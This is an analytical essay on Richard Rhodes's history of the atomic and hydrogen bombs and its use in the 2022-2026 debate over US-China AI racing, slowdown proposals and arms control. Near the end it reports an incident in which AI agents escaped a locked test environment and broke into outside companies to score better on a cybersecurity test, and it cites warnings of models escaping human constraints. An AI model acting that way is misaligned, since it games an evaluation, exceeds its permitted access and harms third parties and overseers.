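Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate and friend of Oppenheimer's, wanted to try negotiating with the Soviets first. Rhodes told Joseph Walker that Rabi hoped both countries might agree not to make bombs another ten or a hundred times more powerful. Rhodes dates this to 1950, but Rabi and Enrico Fermi, as government advisers, had already put a similar proposal in writing in October 1949. President Truman listened to the military instead. The generals reasoned that the Soviets now had a huge army and the bomb, while the Americans had only the bomb, so a bigger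 bomb might restore the balance. Another factor was that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviets, had known about the early American work on hydrogen weapons. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb programme in January 1950.

This decision fits Rhodes's rule loosely. In his telling, Washington mainly feared a Soviet army backed by atomic bombs, and it also worried that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb first. Oppenheimer thought the hydrogen bomb had no real military use because hardly any target was big enough for it. He also pointed out that the United States had more large cities than the Soviet Union, so it had more to lose if both countries had the weapon. A country that alarms its rival into building the same weapon can make the loss it hoped to prevent more likely.

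### Prestige, budgets and the countries that stopped

Rhodes thinks some countries built the bomb for reasons other than fear. He told Patel that France had to have the bomb "because they're French", and that Britain wanted to remain a great power after the war had bankrupted its empire. He credits Churchill with that determination, though Clement Attlee's government made the decision to build a British bomb, in 1947. He told Patel that North Korea had built the bomb out of fear of an enemy, but told Joseph Walker that it had mostly wanted attention and a new patron, preferably the United States.

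Fear also poorly explains why the United States and the Soviet Union built so many bombs, about 70,000 between them by Rhodes's count. He blames much of the American share on competition between the armed services. At first only the Air Force had nuclear weapons, and it reasoned that more targets would require more bombs, which would require more aircraft and so more money. In the 1950s it received 47 per cent of the defence budget. The Navy then said it needed nuclear submarines, and the Army said it needed nuclear cannon.

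The way planners calculated damage raised the number of warheads further. They counted only blast, although Rhodes says most of the destruction comes from fire. In his example of a 300-kiloton bomb over the Pentagon, the blast would reach about as far as the Capitol, but the fire would burn everything out to the Beltway, the ring road ten or fifteen miles from the centre. By counting blast alone, the planners could conclude that destroying Moscow would take sixty warheads. Rhodes thinks the Soviet arsenal grew mainly because factories, including those that made warheads, were supposed to produce 120 per cent of their quota.

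None of this contradicts the rule about why countries start bomb programs. The bigger problem is that the rule covers only countries that went ahead. Sweden stopped because its enemy became more dangerous. It was working on a bomb in the 1950s, and its scientists told Rhodes they had wanted small weapons to slow a Soviet tank invasion. They gave up after the Soviets developed hydrogen bombs, because one or two of those could destroy the whole country and a few small Swedish bombs no longer seemed worth having.

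Others accepted American protection. South Korea tried to build a bomb in the 1970s, and Rhodes says it stopped when Henry Kissinger threatened to withdraw American troops. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries that gave up the bomb got help with nuclear power. Many governments also saw that a small country with a bomb becomes a target for large ones. President Kennedy had worried that there would be dozens of nuclear powers, and today there are nine. Rhodes told Joseph Walker that people had been wrong to assume that any country able to build the bomb would do so. That seems to conflict with his view that the first bomb was all but inevitable, though he could reply that someone had to build one before anyone could offer protection from it. Countries that feared a rival's bomb have responded in several ways besides building their own.

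### An open world

The United States first tried to stay ahead by controlling the supply of uranium ore, and Groves set up a company to corner the world's high-grade uranium. The Soviet Union had its own uranium in Kazakhstan, but Groves apparently didn't realise that a country so big would have some.

Rhodes prefers Niels Bohr's idea of an open world. Scientists make progress by publishing what they find so that others can check it and build on it, and Bohr thought countries could be safe from each other's bombs only if they were similarly open. Windows on Theory argues that Bohr was right, since keeping the general facts secret did not prevent an arms race.

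In early 1946 a State Department committee turned this into the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, named after Dean Acheson, a senior official there, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority. Oppenheimer spent weeks teaching nuclear physics to the other members, most of them engineers and businessmen. As Rhodes described the plan to Patel, every country could have a nuclear industry, but inspectors could go anywhere at any time. If inspectors caught a country making a bomb, the other countries would try diplomacy, then conventional war, and if that failed they would build bombs too. He thought this would give them six months or a year. Until then, every country would be deterred by knowing that the others could also build a bomb.

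This leaves out a large part of the plan, which rejected inspection alone on the grounds that a government could too easily hide a weapons project among its own mines and reactors. It called for an international authority to own the mines and run the dangerous plants, so that a country preparing to cheat would have to seize them openly. Rhodes came closer to describing the plan when he told Joseph Walker that the idea was to internationalise everything, starting with the mining.

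Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch asked Oppenheimer what army would stop a country that cheated. Oppenheimer answered that building a bomb would be an act of war and other countries would respond to it as one. Unsatisfied, Baruch added penalties and insisted that the United States keep its bombs until every other country had signed. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and what the historian Niall Ferguson calls a "frenetic" arms race soon followed (*The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, 2023). Rhodes blames Baruch for the failure, but he also told Joseph Walker that he doubted the Soviets would have accepted any plan that kept them from getting the bomb. If he was right, a better negotiator would have made little difference in 1946.

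Patel objected that stopping a cheat could take too long, since the Second World War lasted more than five years. By the time the others had discovered the cheating, tried diplomacy and fought a war, the cheat might already have the bomb, and they would be behind because they had dismantled theirs.

Rhodes answered that they would not be starting from nothing, since everyone would already have the technology. He suggested thinking of disarmament as lengthening the delivery time. A missile takes about half an hour to get from Missouri to Moscow. If both sides take the warheads off and store them ten miles away, delivery takes three hours. They can keep adding time, each watching the other, until delivery takes six months.

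This answers only part of the objection. Suppose every country is a year away from a bomb, and inspectors catch one cheating after a month. If the others start building at once, they finish one month behind. If they first spend six months on diplomacy and conventional war, in the order Rhodes gave, they finish seven months behind. Better inspection can shorten the one-month delay but not the six-month one, so the plan would have to let countries start rebuilding while they negotiated. But a seven-month lead might be worth less than Patel feared. The United States had the bomb to itself for four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from building one.

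Rhodes concedes that the plan would not have worked in 1946, because nobody had the means to watch closely enough. He thinks those means exist now, but he overstated them when he told Patel that the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for every warhead outside North Korea. The agency mainly checks civilian nuclear material and does not count the great powers' weapons.

### Rhodes on AI

Rhodes learned from Patel in May 2023 that AI researchers had taken up his book. Later in that conversation, he said AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy". He said that it was frightening a lot of people, that others were refusing to face it, and that people had no idea what was coming. He thought there should certainly be laws on AI, since laws had had some success with nuclear weapons.

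Rhodes saw the bomb as a lesson in unintended consequences. Every country that worked on it expected to gain power, and he compared their hopes to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. Instead, the bomb limited their power, because they could no longer risk a large war with each other. As evidence he cited deaths from war, which peaked at about 15 million in 1943 and have since stayed at one or two million a year. But the bomb also created the constant danger of a nuclear war that could kill nearly everyone. He said this history bore on Patel's question about AI, but he never said that AI would limit national power in the same way, and nothing in his argument shows that it would. The limit comes from the threat of retaliation, and AI would have the same effect only if there were an equivalent threat.

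Rhodes was also wary of the Manhattan Project as a model. When Patel asked about people who call for a "Manhattan Project for X", Rhodes said that most problems are not like that one. The basic science was already known, the work was mostly engineering, and a government, not startups, carried it out in secret.

That summer Joseph Walker asked Rhodes how well the comparison between the bomb and AI held up. Rhodes answered with a different comparison, saying that the reaction to AI reminded him of moral panics over new kinds of media. People had said that novels would corrupt young women, and in the 1950s a psychiatrist told Congress that comic books made readers violent. Television and then video games caused similar alarm. He expected the alarm about AI to settle down as well.

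Rhodes was more worried that AI would make truth and lies harder and harder to tell apart, and he had "no idea" what would happen then. He had asked a chatbot to write about a nuclear subject in his style and found the result gassy. He also made fun of AI companies that were asking Washington to regulate them, imagining them saying "Please save us from ourselves" while objecting to being shut down because "I'm getting rich here."

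Rhodes has kept to this view. Late in 2025 he spoke to the employee book club at Anthropic, an AI company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* among his favourite books. In the summer of 2026 he told a reporter from The Information, for the article *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author*, that he was first struck by "the moral panic side" of AI, the feeling that it would destroy the world. He said this had happened with every new technology, and preachers had once called coal the devil's excrement. In his view, people "slowly surround" a technology with laws, morals and customs until it becomes an ordinary part of human life.

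That may be true of coal and comic books, but Rhodes's own account of the bomb is much less comforting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after Hiroshima. Before then, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, one officer on a Soviet submarine refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo that two others wanted to fire. Rhodes told Joseph Walker that a nuclear exchange could have happened on some 13 occasions during the Cold War, and that the world had survived by "dumb luck" and the courage of a few officers. Slow controls are good enough for a technology whose early accidents people can survive. The people he accuses of panic are arguing about whether AI is that kind of technology, and pointing to earlier panics does not settle the question.

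Rhodes doesn't mention China in any of these remarks. When he does discuss China, he treats it as a nuclear power. He told Joseph Walker that China had long kept a small arsenal because it believed that being able to destroy a few cities was enough. It was now planning about 1,500 missiles, he said, which would make a three-sided standoff less stable than the old two-sided one. His readers are the ones who apply his history to competition with China over AI, as in *Notes on Dark Sun*, a post about his later book on the hydrogen bomb.

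## Rhodes's history in the argument over US–China AI competition, 2022 to 2026

Anthropic's employee book club ordered 100 copies of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, according to The Information. Amodei has said he identifies with Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction and later tried to keep it under control. The book appeals to people in AI because its main characters expected their work to change the world, had little time, and could not see what their rivals were doing.

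AI researchers were drawing lessons from the history of the bomb before Rhodes heard from Patel that they were doing so. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) used Rhodes's books to study how countries develop a technology that changes the world. All five major powers of the Second World War had attempted the bomb, so he could compare what held each of them back. He warned against assuming that AI would follow the same course, because the world was not on the brink of total war, AI was not a weapon, and companies might do the work instead of governments. For these reasons he hoped there would be no similar arms race. Companies are now doing the work, as he suggested they might, but his hope of avoiding an arms race looks optimistic.

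### Checking whether there is a race

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in 2022 that scientists should make sure they are in a race before acting as if they are. He compared Szilard's story with that of Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who worked in the late 1950s at RAND, a think tank close to the US Air Force. American intelligence then expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, while the United States had about forty.

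Belfield wrote that in both cases well-meaning and very able people had pushed for a crash programme against a rival that had decided not to have one. He worried that AI scientists would do the same over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. They might believe that China had more than a 10 per cent chance of building AGI first, and call for a national sprint. He wanted them to be highly confident that the rival was sprinting before they joined a sprint themselves.

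Frisch and Peierls could not have met that standard in 1940, and Belfield accepts that the physicists were arguably right to begin. His advice is more useful as a reason to spend heavily on intelligence about a rival, and to stop when the findings are reassuring. He also acknowledges that governments sometimes underestimate rivals, as the Americans did when they expected the Soviets to take much longer to build their first atomic bomb. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, he and a co-author ask governments to watch for what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a military buildup that does not suit the dangers a country really faces.

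### The hydrogen bomb as a closer match

Rhodes's later book *Dark Sun* (1995) may be a better guide to competition with China than the story of the German bomb. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb by 1949, so Americans knew their rival was real. Soviet spies had copied American work, as American AI companies now accuse Chinese companies of doing. Soviet physicists were studying hydrogen weapons before Truman approved the American programme, so American restraint might not have stopped them.

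Even so, a country with a real rival can be wrong about how much it needs to hurry. American officials badly overestimated Soviet strength. In 1950 an American general estimated that the Soviet stockpile might equal or exceed the American one, but at the end of that year the Soviets had five atomic bombs and the Americans had 298. Windows on Theory attributes part of the race that followed to secrecy, because supporters of the hydrogen bomb could use inflated estimates that few people could check.

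In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime research, wanted to postpone the first full hydrogen bomb test and seek an agreement with the Soviets not to test such bombs. The agreement would have been largely self-enforcing, because each side could detect the other's explosions. AI training is harder to monitor. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an outsider cannot easily tell what a company is training inside one.

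The comparison also fails in a way that favours racing. The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb could argue that America already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. Nobody has shown what would deter a country that had much better AI than everyone else.

### The case for a new Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would end up running an AGI project. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

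Their case rests on a real rival, since Chinese companies publish strong AI models that anyone can download and test, whereas Germany never had a working reactor. China also has advantages that wartime Germany lacked. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points out that China leads the United States in electricity generation, builds data centres faster, and has a near monopoly on some of the minerals needed for electronics.

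An American pause would not make the technology go away either. Windows on Theory argues that building an AI system of a given ability gets much cheaper with time, as building a bomb did, so a pause would probably just let several countries reach that ability together. Supporters of racing add that it matters who reaches it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that declining to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if America doesn't win in AI, "it's game over".

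The argument is weakest on how much the United States would lose if China took the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. The bomb's advantage, by contrast, was plain after a single successful test.

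### The gap and China's aims

In the spring of 2026 the United States had a short lead over China. Anthropic had just built Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic expected others, including foreign programmes and makers of open models, to match it within six to eighteen months. Ferguson concludes that the United States had at least six months in which China had nothing comparable.

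He attributes China's lag mainly to computing power. China cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, so it cannot make such chips cheaply in quantity. In May, Anthropic urged Washington to tighten its restrictions and secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It estimated that America would then have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic argues for the restrictions on security grounds, but it also has a commercial interest in them because it competes with Chinese companies.

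China's published policy focuses more on widespread use of AI than on building superhuman AI. In August 2025 its State Council issued the "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. But some Chinese companies have a different goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said the following month that his company was working toward superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The government could also change its priorities quickly if a Chinese company came close to building more powerful AI.

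China is competing hard, but there is little public evidence that its government has started an all-out sprint for superhuman AI. In Ord's account of the American bomb, US spending rose from about $15 million in the first three years to $1.8 billion in the next three. Outsiders could look for a similar jump in Chinese spending on chips and power as a sign of such a sprint.

### How far the German case fits

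Unlike Germany, whose army gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, China is still racing, and no Chinese institution has given up on AI. The open question is whether China could gain a lead large enough to be dangerous, which is harder to estimate than whether it has capable laboratories.

American officials can learn much more about China than Groves could about Germany. They can test published models, count chips and follow researchers' careers. Belfield suggests watching for scientists who suddenly stop publishing, the sign that led physicists in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union to guess that the United States had a bomb project. But officials can't learn directly from published models about military work or about stronger models that a company keeps to itself.

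If the Chinese threat turned out to be small, the American companies would probably carry on. Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because the German threat had gone, and the companies have more reasons to continue than his colleagues did, because they are also competing with each other for customers. Ferguson considers a case in which four of them invest $4 trillion to $9 trillion over five years. Their annual spending would be ten to twenty times the $84 billion a year that Belfield gave as an example of a national sprint, though much of it would pay for serving customers. *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), a RealClearBooks review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the field, reports his conclusion that competition has overridden commitments to safety. Mallaby includes scientific and commercial competition as well as political rivalry, so a reassuring report about China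 would remove only one of the pressures.

The biggest difference is the danger to the builder. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but they could calculate that it would not. They could also estimate a bomb's power with pen and paper before they had the material to make one. Windows on Theory notes that nobody can predict the abilities of future AI systems nearly as well.

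Unlike an atomic bomb at Los Alamos, an AI system can escape by itself, and this has already happened on a small scale. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

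### Adding the danger of racing to the inequality

The earlier formula recommended building if *p* × *L* > *C*, where *C* was only money. For AI, *C* should also include the harm that hurrying might cause. Let *M* be the money, *r* the extra chance of a catastrophe because the builders rushed, and *D* the loss if that catastrophe happens. Then racing makes sense only if

*p* × *L* > *M* + *r* × *D*.

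Here *p* is the chance that the rival gains a dangerous lead if one's own side goes more slowly. Suppose *L* is still $1,000 billion and *M* is still $2 billion. Let *D* be $3,000 billion, on the assumption that losing control of AI would be worse than losing the race. These figures are invented to show how the answer changes.

| Chance of rival's lead, *p* | Added chance of catastrophe, *r* | Loss avoided, *p* × *L* (billions) | Full cost, *M* + *r* × *D* (billions) | Race? |
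|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 100 | 2 | Yes |
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 32 | Yes |
| 10% | 5% | 100 | 152 | No |
| 30% | 5% | 300 | 152 | Yes |

With *p* at 10 per cent, racing becomes a mistake in this example once *r* passes about 3.3 per cent. Amodei has put the chance of AI going very badly at 25 per cent. Only the risk that comes from hurrying counts towards *r*, but if that were a fifth of his total, *r* would be 5 per cent and racing would be a mistake. Someone who thought China much more likely to gain a dangerous lead would still race, as the last row shows.

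The formula also assumes that racing removes all the danger from the rival. If racing only cut *p* from 10 to 5 per cent, the loss avoided would fall to 50 billion, and an *r* of 1.6 per cent would be enough to cancel it. Racing could even raise *p* by frightening the rival into hurrying too.

By saying "game over", Bessent treats *L* as close to infinite. That used to settle the argument in favour of building, but it no longer does if the builder's own technology could cause a loss just as large. When both losses are enormous, money hardly matters, and racing is worthwhile only if *p* ÷ *r* is greater than *D* ÷ *L*. People therefore have to compare the two dangers, however frightening one of them sounds.

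### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei and of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted to be able to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now. Their request implies that competition leaves a single company little choice, but that governments could give it more choice by acting together.

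Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the hostile reply from China's commerce ministry. Amodei thinks a larger lead gives American companies time to be careful, but the Chinese government sees that lead as a threat.

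In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei set out principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next. If the American lead is six months, one such wait would use up at most a third to a half of it. Repeating the wait with each new model could use up the rest unless Chinese companies slowed down too. They might, because they learn partly by training on the outputs of American models. Under Amodei's plan, the Chinese threat therefore limits how long companies should wait but does not rule out waiting.

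David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). In September he had told the companies to slow down by themselves if they were worried. He preferred to let courts hold them liable for harm (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Neither objection depends on China. If companies are free to slow down, China has not taken that choice away, although any company that slows alone may lose customers to the others. Trump did cite the rivalry in May, when he postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models, saying that America was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. In the formula, a comfortable lead lowers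 *p* and leaves more room for caution.

Also in November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. If China's leaders believe this, they have their own reason to slow down, and the two governments share a danger they could negotiate about. The essay is weak evidence of what China will do, because an essay is easy to publish and does not commit China to anything. But dismissing it as a trick would repeat the reasoning Groves used to explain away German scientists' open publications.

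Ferguson's paper of June 2026 describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of American companies and the other between the United States and China. He compares the American lead to the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, and thinks it is dangerous because Chinese leaders might fear a crippling cyberattack and act first. Perhaps they would claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, which would give them a hold over the island's chip factories. He recommends an arms control agreement to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, and believes China has good reason to negotiate while it is behind.

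On this view, a country with a rival has more than one choice, but the bargain would be difficult. As Ferguson says, the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. China, by contrast, would be agreeing to remain second. It would probably want access to advanced chips in return, but Amodei wants Washington to restrict that access further.
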